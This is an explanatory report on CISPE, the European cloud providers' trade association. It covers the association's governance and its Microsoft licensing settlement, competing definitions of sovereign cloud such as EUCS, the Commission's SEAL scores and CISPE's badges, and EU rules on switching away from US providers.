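# CISPE and the European debate on cloud and AI compute sovereignty

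## What is CISPE, and whom does it speak for?

Cloud Infrastructure Services Providers in Europe (CISPE) is a trade association in Brussels. Its members rent out cloud infrastructure, meaning the computing power, storage and networking that customers use over the internet to run their own software. A hospital, for example, can pay for a share of a provider's servers instead of buying its own. It keeps its patient records and booking system there, and the provider handles the machines, electricity and repairs. Cloud infrastructure has gradually become the default way of organising computer systems, according to the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025), and most digital services, including AI, now run on it.

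The largest cloud providers are called hyperscalers. The three that matter most in Europe are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. All three are American, and according to EUISS they held more than two-thirds of the European market in 2025. CISPE campaigns on the resulting questions of who controls the infrastructure Europe uses and what the EU should do about it.

A European customer of a US provider might worry first about its data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data, even if the data is stored on a server in Frankfurt. The power is "subject to legal process", according to *Don't let hyperscalers hijack digital sovereignty, EC told*, from the news digest Briefly, but that process is American, and the European customer may have no part in it.

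The other worry is that a provider might suspend a service because its government orders it to. A hospital or ministry could not quickly move its systems elsewhere. Clotilde Bômont of EUISS has discussed how Europe's lack of autonomy could be used for blackmail in a political or economic dispute. A government can gain leverage from being able to cut off a service without ever doing so, so the risk is hard to measure by counting past incidents.

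### Members, seats and votes

CISPE's founders registered it as a Belgian non-profit on 31 October 2016, according to Companyweb's *Information about Cloud Infrastructure Service Providers in Europe*. They wanted lawmakers to understand how renting out infrastructure differs from selling finished software, and they began by producing a data protection code of conduct for the industry. The association has since written more codes and technical frameworks, helped to found Gaia-X (a European association that sets common rules for cloud services), and lobbied on public procurement, energy and software licensing. Its secretary general, Francisco Mingorance, has spoken for it publicly through most of the events below. He still held the post in June 2026, when he spoke for CISPE in its *Four European operators put digital sovereignty to the test* (2026).

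Most of CISPE's members are companies little known outside the industry, such as Leaseweb in the Netherlands, Aruba in Italy, Anexia in Austria and Outscale, the cloud arm of the French software group Dassault Systèmes. CISPE, which counts AWS among its founders, had 25 members in mid-2022 and 39 by early 2025.

AWS also helped run the association for years. A release carried by Outscale (2022) lists AWS's vice president for public policy as a board member, alongside a representative of the French cloud company OVH. AWS had a vote, but the rules at the time gave some protection against domination by a large company. Every board decision needed two majorities, one among European members and one among small and medium-sized members, so AWS could be outvoted.

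CISPE changed its governance rules twice within four months. On 18 October 2024 its General Assembly, meeting in Lisbon, reserved at least 75% of board seats for small and medium-sized companies headquartered in Europe, and required that 75% of all members be European. Both thresholds had been 50% (CISPE, 2024). On 13 February 2025 the Assembly voted without opposition to close the board to non-Europeans. Under the new articles, non-European cloud vendors with more than €10 billion in annual revenue could take part only as "adherent members", without influence on governance (CISPE, 2025).

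AWS left the board at that meeting. CISPE said that AWS, like the European firms Gigas and UpCloud, "chose not to seek re-election", but the amended articles would have made AWS ineligible for a seat anyway. AWS stayed in the association but lost its vote, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *AWS leaves CISPE board as organization pushes for European only leadership*.

Microsoft had joined as an adherent a month earlier. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to become latest member of CISPE*, AWS opposed the admission but the board outvoted it. A CISPE spokesperson justified the decision by saying that the association and Microsoft were "very much in alignment" in many areas. AWS and Microsoft are now both adherents, whom CISPE's 2026 members page describes as "observers only", with no voting rights and with restrictions on which activities they may join.

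CISPE uses the word "European" a little more loosely than the slogans suggest. It includes the United Kingdom, and Jake Madders of the British firm Hyve won a board seat at the February 2025 meeting. The €10 billion threshold applies only to very large companies, so smaller American providers can be full members, as Vultr is, as long as three-quarters of the members are European. In ITPro's *CISPE governance pivot is ‘deeply rooted in European interests,’ board member claims*, Madders defended the new board rule as a commitment to an independent European cloud, while a security architect at Check Point Software worried that it might alienate the large providers that many European customers rely on.

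CISPE has been inconsistent about whom it represents. In October 2024 it called itself the only trade body "exclusively representing" European cloud infrastructure providers and their customers. Nine months later, its *Sovereign Cloud Manifesto* (2025) claimed that CISPE gives a voice to everyone "from local SMEs to global hyperscale cloud providers", then added a few lines later that its board is exclusively European. The two descriptions are compatible only if members can have a voice without a vote, as AWS and Microsoft do under the present articles. When CISPE speaks on sovereignty, it therefore speaks for its European members, despite the manifesto's wider claim.

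### The Sovereign Cloud Committee

The February 2025 reform also created a committee on sovereignty and strategic autonomy, which by July was publishing as the Sovereign Cloud Committee. Leaseweb co-chairs the committee, whose job is to steer CISPE's positions on procurement, energy, standards and the certification of sovereign providers, and to argue for them in the debate on the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the European Commission was then preparing.

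In its manifesto, CISPE lists Leaseweb, Anexia, Aruba, Opiquad, Outscale, NumSpot, Infomaniak, Jotelulu and Genesis as initial members and endorsers. All are European and far smaller than the hyperscalers. To join, a company must be under European control and meet standards equivalent to EUCS or SecNumCloud. SecNumCloud is the French state's security label for cloud services. EUCS is the EU's proposed certification scheme, which was not yet final because governments had not agreed on it.

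CISPE (2025) set out the ownership test when it launched the manifesto on 4 July. A member of the committee must have its global headquarters in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). At least 85% of its ultimate beneficial owners must be companies with headquarters in that area or individuals with European nationality. The member must also show that it is independent of non-European governments. Its chief executive or chief financial officer certifies all this, so admission relies on the company's own declaration. Infomaniak is based in Switzerland, which is outside the area, so on a strict reading it could endorse the manifesto but not join the committee.

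Hyperscalers from outside Europe may not take part in the committee or influence it. CISPE's wording also denies them access to any of the committee's "outputs, decisions, or publications", which is almost certainly not meant literally, since the manifesto is on a public website. Observer status gives AWS and Microsoft access to some of the association's discussions, and CISPE clearly wanted to keep them out of this one on sovereignty.

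### Money from the firms it campaigns against

None of this answers the main objection to CISPE, that an association with American members and American money cannot credibly speak for European sovereignty. AWS told Bloomberg in 2024 that it "has regularly made voluntary contributions to CISPE", and compared this to the ordinary support that large companies give trade associations. Microsoft paid CISPE a lump sum the same year. It is hard to tell how much of CISPE's budget comes from such payments, because Companyweb shows no annual accounts for the association.

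CISPE replies that European providers control it. When NumSpot and Infomaniak joined in June 2025, CISPE (2025) stressed that a board of European providers takes all decisions, that at least three-quarters of members must be European, and that overseas hyperscalers are welcome as non-voting observers. It had made a similar argument about Microsoft's admission, saying that adherents cannot sit on the board and therefore cannot influence its policy (heise online, *EU cloud association Cispe*).

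That conclusion does not follow, because a donor without a board seat can still matter to an organisation that would miss its money. Mingorance said in October 2024, three months after the Microsoft payment, that CISPE now had "the financial security" to campaign for the sector. A new fee structure was one source of that security, and Microsoft was presumably another. A better test of the objection is what CISPE did when its American backers wanted different things, and there is one well-documented case.

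### The Microsoft settlement

In November 2022 CISPE complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's software licences. Many organisations depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and its database, SQL Server. CISPE alleged that Microsoft's terms made these products more expensive or less capable on a rival's cloud than on Azure, and so pushed customers towards Azure. The complaint suited both the small European providers and AWS, Azure's largest competitor.

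On 11 July 2024 CISPE (2024) announced that it would withdraw the complaint. Microsoft promised a version of its Azure Stack HCI product that European providers could run on their own machines, with features that had been hard for them to offer: virtual desktops that several users share, free extended security updates, and pay-as-you-go licences for SQL Server. If Microsoft did not deliver within nine months, CISPE would refile. In return CISPE agreed not to start or support complaints on these issues "in Europe or elsewhere", although it could still answer regulators' questions and keep campaigning. AWS had no part in the talks and, like Google and the Chinese provider AliCloud, got nothing from the deal.

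CISPE described Microsoft's payment as a contribution towards three years of litigation and campaign costs, but did not publish the sum. Bloomberg's *Google had €470 million to spare so it offered to derail Microsoft’s antitrust pact* (Stolton, 2024) put the contribution at €10 million, while Reuters' *Microsoft in $22 million deal to settle cloud complaint, ward off regulators* (2024) reported that Microsoft had offered about €20 million in total. The figures may well be compatible, because Reuters also reported that Microsoft would compensate CISPE's members for revenue they had lost to licensing costs, and a total that included this compensation would exceed the payment to the association alone.

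Days before the announcement, Google had tried to stop it. Stolton, working from confidential documents and unnamed sources, described an offer of about €455 million in licences for Google's cloud technology over five years, plus €14 million in cash, on condition that CISPE continued its complaint. AWS would have added about €6 million, bringing the cash to about €20 million, roughly what Reuters' sources said Microsoft was offering. CISPE's members rejected the offer from Google and AWS.

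Critics outside the association condemned the settlement with Microsoft. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns for cloud customers, pointed out in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and CISPE’s settlement in long-running cloud antitrust dispute proves controversial* that CISPE had set conditions in April 2023 for any deal. It had to cover every provider operating in Europe, benefit all customers and be open to scrutiny. The settlement left out the two largest rivals and kept its terms private. Mark Boost, who runs the British provider Civo, called it a case of a powerful company "paying for the silence of a trade body". Nicky Stewart, a former head of technology at the UK Cabinet Office, told Computer Weekly that CISPE would damage its credentials if it did not disclose the details.

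The episode is strong evidence that AWS did not control CISPE. AWS still had a board seat and had offered money in support of the other side, yet it lost, and six months later it lost again over Microsoft's admission. Boost's charge is harder to rebut. CISPE accepted money from a US hyperscaler and gave up its right to complain about that company's licences when an EU investigation might have produced remedies for everyone. What CISPE obtained served its members' business, which includes running Microsoft software for customers who want it. Better terms for that business help European providers compete with Azure, but do little to make them or their customers less dependent on Microsoft.

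The promised software also repeatedly fell short of the settlement's terms, according to *Microsoft and CISPE Agree to New Commercial Terms* (Oladimeji, 2025). CISPE had set up an observatory to monitor the deal, with Microsoft among its participants, and the observatory rated Microsoft "Amber" in February 2025, according to CISPE's publications list. CISPE could have gone back to the Commission, but it negotiated again instead.

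The follow-up agreement, which CISPE (2025) announced on 18 July, replaced a product with licensing terms. Qualified members may now sell Microsoft software on a pay-as-you-go basis, at prices closer to Azure's. They also no longer have to tell Microsoft who their customers are, which mattered to firms that had been giving their client lists to a competitor. CISPE (2025) also lists as a gain a five-year guarantee on the continuation and pricing of Microsoft's older licensing programme for hosting companies. However, customers of Microsoft 365, the office suite, must still use Microsoft's own identity system, Entra ID, as TechRadar's *European cloud providers claim success over Microsoft in latest CISPE court battle* noted.

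Hyperscalers cannot use the new terms, and at first neither could European providers that stayed outside CISPE. The programme was open to existing members and to eligible companies that joined in the following months, and Microsoft promised to consider widening it after a first-year review. This gave small providers a commercial reason to join CISPE, unrelated to sovereignty. It also confirmed critics' 2024 complaint that the benefits would be limited to CISPE members.

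Even after the settlement, CISPE has supported tighter EU regulation of the hyperscalers. In its July 2025 manifesto, it asked the EU to bring cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant digital platforms. In June 2026, it welcomed provisional findings under the Act but objected that they left out Google.

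## What does CISPE count as a sovereign cloud?

CISPE now calls a cloud service sovereign for European customers only if Europeans control the provider and no foreign government can access the data or switch the service off. Its first statement on the subject, published in 2022, was much looser, and a US provider could have met most of its conditions. The stricter definition had already taken shape in Gaia-X by then.

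### Gaia-X and its labels

Gaia-X, which CISPE helped to found, began in 2020 as a joint project of France and Germany. It sets common rules that are meant to let customers combine services from different providers, but does not operate a cloud of its own. It also has three levels of label, with criteria on trust, data sovereignty, transparency and compliance. Level 3, the highest, also requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU and to be under European control. European companies cited both requirements in an open letter carried in Global Security Mag's *EUCS* (2024). A US provider with a data centre in Frankfurt might therefore earn a lower label but could not earn Level 3.

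CISPE promoted the labels because they would help buyers find European services and public buyers could write them into tenders. CISPE (2025) claimed that if 10% of European cloud procurement used Gaia-X labels, €20 billion a year could flow into European cloud infrastructure. That implies total procurement of about €200 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the market. In *Technical is political*, Bômont (2025) puts worldwide revenue in 2024 at around €282 billion for infrastructure cloud services, and nearly €723 billion when applications such as office software are included. The implied total is plausible only if it includes applications, in which case much of the money would not go to infrastructure providers.

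Gaia-X has drawn criticism for slow results and for letting the hyperscalers in. AWS, Microsoft and Google joined early on. The French provider Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021, complaining that the association was reinforcing the status quo. Gaia-X (2026) dates the operational launch of its labels to its 2025 summit, five years after the project began. At the summit, Gaia-X and CISPE opened a first catalogue of labelled services, and the first providers reached Level 3. CISPE has promised to deliver up to 3,000 compliant services.

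Gaia-X adopted a definition that excludes the hyperscalers even though they took part in it. The delay is the more serious criticism, because buyers had no working label until years after Gaia-X had defined a sovereign service.

### The EUCS dispute

The same two conditions, European headquarters and European control, nearly became part of an official EU certificate. After the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began work on a single cloud security scheme, the EUCS, to replace differing national standards. The agency released a first draft in December 2020. A certificate would show that a service met requirements for security measures such as encryption, malware protection and redundancy at one of three levels, "basic", "substantial" or "high". Providers would also have to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to it.

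The Commission then asked ENISA to go beyond disclosure and require that data at the top level be out of reach of non-European law. According to Bômont, this meant that providers would have to host and process data only in the EU, have their headquarters in Europe and be majority-owned by Europeans. In later discussions, these requirements formed a separate tier above "high", known as "High+".

France, Italy, Spain and Germany supported the idea, which reportedly drew on France's SecNumCloud label. In July 2022 Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed a joint paper against it. They objected that it would exclude too many companies and bring political criteria into a technical scheme. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU agreed. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, argued that the draft would "by design" keep non-European vendors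 out of the top level.

The governments also had practical reasons. Bômont notes that the Netherlands and Poland had agreements with US hyperscalers, while many French companies had already spent heavily to comply with SecNumCloud. The Baltic and eastern European states, frequent targets of Russian cyberattacks, wanted the best off-the-shelf protection, which American firms often sold. Supporters of the requirements tended to worry more about US intelligence agencies.

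The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive lets governments require critical organisations to use certified services, so EUCS certificates, though meant to be voluntary, could become a condition of selling to hospitals, energy companies and ministries. This weakens supporters' argument that a voluntary top tier would shut nobody out of the wider market.

ENISA's draft of May 2023 kept requirements on data location and the primacy of European law. Twelve states led by the Netherlands opposed the draft. The next draft, in March 2024, dropped the sovereignty requirements and left them to national regulators. Eighteen companies, including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, OVHcloud and Aruba, protested in the open letter of April 2024. They argued that buyers would trust the highest certificate without realising that its holder might be subject to the US CLOUD Act, and that separate national rules would split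 the market the scheme was meant to unite.

Some of the eighteen signatories, such as Aruba and Gigas, are CISPE members, but CISPE itself did not sign. The signatories wanted European headquarters and control to be compulsory. CISPE's published position on the scheme was softer. Its *Digital Sovereignty Principles*, drafted in 2021 and published in 2022, proposed that a provider certified at the "high" level should refuse unlawful requests for customer data through "any appropriate mechanisms", and listed European ownership, exclusive European jurisdiction "and/or technical means". On the most natural reading, a US-owned provider could have met that standard through strong encryption.

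The scheme has made little progress since. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain* reported that the discussion came off the responsible expert group's agenda in June 2024. In 2025 the Commission considered opening certification to non-technical risks. Eurosmart supported this in *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, arguing that the existing Cybersecurity Act lacked the provisions "High+" needed. But the revised Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026 would base certification solely on technical criteria and exclude sovereignty requirements, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

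A final draft of the EUCS was still pending a month later, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The European Commission expects work on it to resume, with the new Cybersecurity Act and CADA dealing with sovereignty instead. The opponents have largely won the argument over the certificate, and the supporters must now pursue their aims through CADA. That act was still a proposal in November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

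### From customer control to European control

CISPE's soft line on the EUCS was consistent with the rest of its 2022 principles, which described sovereignty as the customer's freedom to choose technology and control over how providers protect their data, how secure the service is and which laws apply. A provider had to offer storage and processing within the European Economic Area, for example, and assess the risk from foreign laws with cross-border reach. It also had to commit to challenging requests from law enforcement and publish how many it received. Outside the clause on the "high" level, the principles set no requirements for who owned the provider. This suited AWS, which was then on CISPE's board, but the European members also accepted the principles, though they could have outvoted AWS.

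In an update on 26 March 2025, six weeks after AWS left its board, CISPE said that Europe needed "Trump-Proof cloud services" and added three principles to its existing ones. Public buyers should favour European providers where comparable services exist, or justify choosing a foreign one. Customers should be able to buy services that operate entirely under EU jurisdiction, which CISPE said required European-owned infrastructure and software free from foreign control. European providers should pool resources in joint offerings through open frameworks.

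CISPE insisted that its 2022 principles remained valid and that it still opposed protectionism, but its 2025 principles changed its position substantially. Under the 2022 principles, a customer could be sovereign on an American cloud if it had enough choice and safeguards. The 2025 principles also required the option of a provider that no foreign government could influence, and called for public money to help such providers grow. A preference for European suppliers is protectionist in the ordinary sense of the word, even if a buyer can depart from it by giving reasons.

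CISPE attributed the change to geopolitical uncertainty. The timing supports that, because many European governments were reconsidering their dependence on the United States at the time. The change was presumably also easier to agree on because AWS had lost its vote.

### The Commission's score

In October 2025 the European Commission needed its own working definition of cloud sovereignty because it was buying cloud services for the EU institutions. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives and sets out two ways to assess each bid.

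The first is a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for each objective, from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies). The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects any bid that falls below it on any objective. The second is a Sovereignty Score, which counts towards the quality mark of the remaining bids. For each objective, the buyer divides the points earned by the maximum available and multiplies the result by a weight. The buyer then adds the eight results to get a percentage.

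The table applies the real weights to two invented services. The first belongs to a foreign company and gets zero for strategic and legal sovereignty, but full marks for every other objective. The second belongs to a European company and gets full marks for those two objectives and half marks for the rest.

| Objective | Weight | Foreign-controlled service | European service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | 0 | 15 |
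| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| Operational | 15% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| Technology | 15% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **75** | **62.5** |

The foreign-controlled service scores 12.5 points higher even though a foreign government could reach it. The example is extreme, since no US provider would get full marks for an EU-based supply chain, but it shows how an average can hide a failure on the point that matters most to CISPE.

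CISPE's *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) attacked the framework on these grounds. It argued that a cloud is either sovereign or not, just as food is either organic or not, and predicted that most European providers would score lower than foreign hyperscalers. It said a company that failed the ownership and control tests could "make up the numbers through investment or participation in EU schemes". CISPE wanted Gaia-X Level 3 as the benchmark instead.

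However, CISPE did not mention the minimum levels. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* confirms that these take precedence over the score, and that a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. A service that earned nothing for legal sovereignty would almost certainly have fallen short of SEAL-2, the level the tender required, so the buyer would have rejected it before comparing scores.

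A narrower version of CISPE's objection still holds. SEAL-2 allows "indirect control" by companies outside the EU, and a provider can meet it on the legal objective by setting up separate entities to isolate the service. Only SEAL-3 requires that foreign law cannot apply at all. If two bids both pass SEAL-2, the one with weaker protection from foreign law could still score higher overall through strong marks on other objectives. The Commission gave the legal objective a weight of only 10% because the procurement procedure already contained safeguards in that area.

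There is also a good case for grading. Almost every cloud depends on foreign chips, and the Commission concedes in its guidance that this makes SEAL-4 unrealistic for now. The Uptime Institute, which uses its own graded sovereignty levels, also warns that even rigorous controls cannot eliminate supply-chain risks. A town library's website needs less protection than a defence ministry's files, and a graded scale lets buyers choose a service that fits their needs. Markus Ostertag, chief AWS technologist at the IT services company adesso, told InfoQ (2025) that sovereignty "doesn't mean autarky" and is more about resilience against specific scenarios. His job gives him an interest in that view, but the point is sound.

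The comparison with organic food is weaker than it looks, because EU rules allow processed food to carry the organic label if at least 95% of its agricultural ingredients are organic. A sovereignty label also needs a threshold, since no provider makes everything itself. CISPE can fairly demand that some failures disqualify a service, however good the rest of it is. The Commission's minimum levels already work this way, and the disagreement is over whether SEAL-2 was a high enough minimum.

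The Commission awarded the contract, worth up to €180 million over six years, in April 2026. Simpson's *EU debuts new digital sovereignty assessment tools* lists the winners as Post Telecom, STACKIT, Scaleway and Proximus, all European. The winners do not bear out CISPE's prediction that hyperscalers would outscore European providers. But a European contractor can rely on foreign technology and still reach SEAL-2, so the winners' nationality does not establish how independent their services are.

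### CISPE's own badges

Six days after the Commission announced the award, CISPE launched a rival definition of sovereign cloud. CISPE's *Verifiably Sovereign* (2026) presented it as a remedy for "sovereignty washing", the association's term for selling a foreign-controlled service as sovereign. Providers can apply for two badges. CISPE awards them to individual services, so one company can sell both sovereign and non-sovereign products.

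The Sovereign badge depends mainly on control. The provider must have its registered office and main establishment in the area where it claims to be sovereign. No outside company may control it, veto its decisions or appoint most of its board, and its directors and executives must not be subject to conflicting foreign laws through their nationality or residence. Everything critical to the service must be located in the area, and nobody outside may have the technical ability to operate the service or access customers' data.

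CISPE (2026) still allows foreign technology, but a provider that uses foreign equipment must test the manufacturer's updates before installing them, check for hidden ways to disable the machines, and keep a tested plan for switching to an alternative. These precautions are sensible but do not give a provider new chips if an exporting government cuts off supply. CISPE therefore awards its yes-or-no badge despite this dependency, which it had criticised the Commission for trying to measure.

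The Resilient badge, for services CISPE earlier called "operationally resilient", has a much lighter legal requirement. The provider only has to be legally established in the area, which a foreign company can achieve through a subsidiary. But CISPE (2026) sets stricter technical conditions. Only the customer may control the keys that decrypt its data, and the customer must be able to make backups with other companies' tools and restore them elsewhere. As with the Sovereign badge, the provider must be able to maintain the whole service itself or through at least two other firms.

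Mingorance compared the Sovereign badge to puncture-proof tyres and the Resilient badge to run-flat tyres, which let a driver carry on after a puncture. The comparison slightly overstates what the Resilient badge offers, because much of the protection depends on the customer. CISPE acknowledges that users of Resilient services must set up their own encryption and backups and arrange spare capacity or another provider. A hospital that skipped those steps could still lose its booking system for weeks.

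Both badges also apply outside Europe. In CISPE's example, a Japanese provider could be sovereign in Japan and resilient in Europe. By the same logic, an American provider could be sovereign in the United States. This is reasonable because sovereignty is tied to territory, but it means buyers have to check which area a badge refers to.

A provider first declares that its service complies. It may then display a "Declared" badge for six months while an independent firm audits the service. CISPE awards the full badge once it receives a satisfactory report. Providers had declared more than 40 services by the launch on 23 April 2026, including AI assistants, public cloud and storage. Three French data-centre operators, ETIX, Phocea DC and Thésée Datacenter, joined on 30 June along with the Spanish provider Gigas. All four were still self-certified when Le Monde Informatique's *Souveraineté cloud*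 reported on them in July. The six-month period ended in October for the services declared by the launch and runs until the end of December for these four providers.

### The hyperscalers' answer

The hyperscalers have responded to demands for sovereignty with special European versions of their clouds. AWS built its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, separate from its other regions, and runs it through German subsidiaries. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (Isik, 2026), a sponsored article by the company's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, presents the service as a way for organisations to keep full control of their data while using AWS's technology. On this view, sovereignty depends on where the data is and who can operate the service.

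The AWS offer could not earn CISPE's Sovereign badge, because an American company owns it. It might earn the Resilient badge. A German subsidiary would pass the legal test, but AWS would have to prove that the subsidiary could maintain the service without its parent's help. CISPE denies that the Resilient badge is a back door for non-sovereign services, and says its conditions on portability and encryption reduce dependency. But if AWS or Microsoft met those conditions, CISPE would have little ground for refusing them the badge.

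Bômont writes that such offers provide real technical protection but cannot fully eliminate the risk of outside interference. They also win customers who wanted a sovereign service and might otherwise have bought from a European company. This is a commercial problem for CISPE's members, and it would remain even if the protection were perfect.

### Can CISPE certify its own members?

CISPE's members gain if buyers accept its definition, which is a reason to be careful with it. A committee of 14 cloud providers, including Leaseweb, Aruba and Outscale, wrote the rules, and these companies could apply for the badges themselves. CISPE (2026) stresses that hyperscalers took no part, but the 14 companies have commercial interests too, since a strict ownership test disqualifies their largest competitors.

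The audits are a safeguard, because an outside firm can check a company's voting rights or the location of its servers. But the provider commissions the audit, and CISPE oversees the auditing, issues the badges and charges providers for advice on how to qualify. BYCYB, a French certification body that advised CISPE on the framework, hopes to be one of the first auditors. The French cybersecurity agency has accredited it to audit SecNumCloud, so it has relevant expertise, but it would be checking compliance with rules it helped write and would profit from their wide adoption.

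Public authorities could avoid most of these conflicts by running a label themselves. Knebel (2026), in *Souverän ist, wer es draufdruckt. Die SCCON 2026 im Nachklapp*, reported that "sovereign" appeared on almost every stand at a German public-sector technology fair in October, and that nearly every vendor meant something different by it. He called for a German seal modelled on the Blue Angel, the government's environmental label. Until a public label exists, buyers can use CISPE's published criteria as a list of questions for any provider. A "Declared" badge rests only on the seller's word, while an audited badge is good evidence that a service meets CISPE's rules. It won't be clear whether CISPE enforces those rules against its own members until one of their services fails an audit.

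## How would CISPE reduce dependence on US providers for cloud and AI compute?

CISPE wants to make it easier for customers to leave US providers, and wants European providers to get more of the public money and electricity that new data centres need. It argues for both on the grounds that Europe depends too heavily on American companies. Market figures largely support this claim for cloud services, but are much less informative about AI.

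### How large is the dependence?

According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about that level since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70%, and smaller American and Asian companies account for the rest.

European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. On these figures, their sales rose from roughly €3 billion to €9 billion, while other providers' sales rose from about €7 billion to €52 billion. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, each have 2% of the market.

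John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, attributes the gap to scale. US cloud providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he calls "an impossible hill to climb" for any challenger. He expects European providers to keep serving local customers with specific needs, sometimes as partners of the US companies. CISPE wants European providers to pool their capacity across borders through projects such as Fulcrum and the SECA API. Pooling would let small companies bid for larger contracts, but they would still have far less than €10 billion a quarter to invest.

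Synergy's market shares measure revenue from infrastructure, development platforms and hosted private clouds. Revenue is an imperfect guide to dependence, because a euro spent hosting a ministry's public website counts the same as a euro spent hosting its tax records.

Synergy does not give a separate share for AI compute. It reports that services specific to generative AI, such as renting AI chips, grew by 140–160%, but not which companies earn the revenue. US companies probably have a similar lead in rented AI compute, given their lead in cloud, but the 15% and 70% figures do not establish this.

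A data centre in Europe with a European owner may still be full of computers controlled by US companies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's impact assessment for CADA, which found that operators often lease new data-centre space to AWS, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

### Making it easier to leave

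The EU's main remedy for lock-in is the Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Suppose a hospital wants to move its booking system from AWS to Aruba. Under the text that the Council of the EU (2023) published, AWS can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 calendar days to complete the move, and must help the hospital and keep the service running in the meantime.

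If a 30-day transition isn't technically feasible, AWS must explain why within 14 working days of the request and can take up to seven months. The hospital may also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks it needs. A normal switch should therefore take about three months, and a difficult one about nine unless the hospital asks for longer. Afterwards, the hospital has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before AWS must erase it.

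The contract must list all the data and digital assets that the hospital can take with it. A provider can hold back data about the internal workings of its service if exporting it might expose trade secrets, but it cannot use this exception to delay the switch.

Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers for switching, but only enough to cover their direct costs. From that date, they may not charge for it at all (Arcep, 2026). Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, has already proposed a charge of €0 for transferring the data because it found that sending data over existing infrastructure adds no cost under standard conditions. Customers will still pay their own staff for the move and may owe a penalty for ending a contract early.

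The rules are strongest for the services that are easiest to move. A provider of basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, must take reasonable measures to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning comparable results on the new service. A provider of development platforms or finished software must offer open interfaces but does not have to help the customer get the same results elsewhere. If the hospital built its booking system around a database that only AWS offers, it could take its data but might still have to rewrite the system.

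The Data Act gives customers of European providers the same switching rights, so a customer of Aruba can use them to move to Azure. The law helps European providers only if customers want what they sell. It therefore does more for competition than for sovereignty.

CISPE had worked on a voluntary code for switching between cloud providers for years before the Data Act. CISPE (2018) reported that its members had been drafting rules since April 2018 with the Commission and EuroCIO, an association of large IT users, in a working group called SWIPO (Switching and Porting). Alban Schmutz of OVH, then CISPE's chairman, co-chaired the infrastructure side of the group. CISPE quoted him as saying it was important for responsible providers "to anticipate the regulation".

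The European Commission's *Presentation of Codes of Conduct on cloud switching and data portability* (2019) records that SWIPO presented two codes in December 2019. According to CISPE, eight of its members, including AWS, OVHcloud and Aruba, later declared the first 21 services under the infrastructure code. Customers could use these declarations to see how each company supported switching. But the code was voluntary, so it didn't help customers of providers that stayed out. The Data Act closed that gap by binding every provider.

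To help its members comply, CISPE (2024) then published a framework, based partly on the SWIPO codes, that pairs the Data Act's articles on switching with controls that a provider can put in place. *Don't Stall the Data Act* (CISPE, 2025), published eight days before the rules began to apply, called the law "not perfect" but essential, opposed any delay, and dismissed critics who thought it protectionist as "cloud cowboys". It also pointed out that many organisations had already spent time and money on compliance, so a delay would have rewarded competitors that had not.

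The rules may still change, because the Commission has proposed amendments in its Digital Omnibus, a package that revises several digital laws at once. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The ban on switching charges will therefore take effect before Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating.

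An earlier compromise text from the Council would have made fairly modest changes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. Smaller providers, and those that had largely adapted a service to one customer, would have been exempt from most switching duties, but not from the ban on charges, under contracts concluded on or before 12 September 2025. Providers of basic infrastructure would have received neither exemption, so CISPE's members would have gained little for their core business.

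The same text would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. A large penalty could deter a customer from leaving as effectively as a switching charge. Greenberg Traurig also notes that neither the Commission nor the Council has made clear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand the transfer of their data.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) proposes a much larger change. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the wider technology industry, wants platform and software services fully excluded from the switching rules because it considers the rules "structurally incompatible" with those services. It has a point, because two software products rarely do exactly the same things. But customers would lose their switching rights for the services that are hardest to leave.

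### Competition law and bundled AI

CISPE's manifesto asks the EU to bring cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. The largest providers would then face standing rules of conduct, whereas an ordinary competition case starts only after a complaint or investigation and can take years. CISPE's complaint about Microsoft's licences took 20 months and ended in a private settlement that left out Microsoft's largest rivals. Rules under the Act would protect customers and competitors whether or not they belonged to CISPE.

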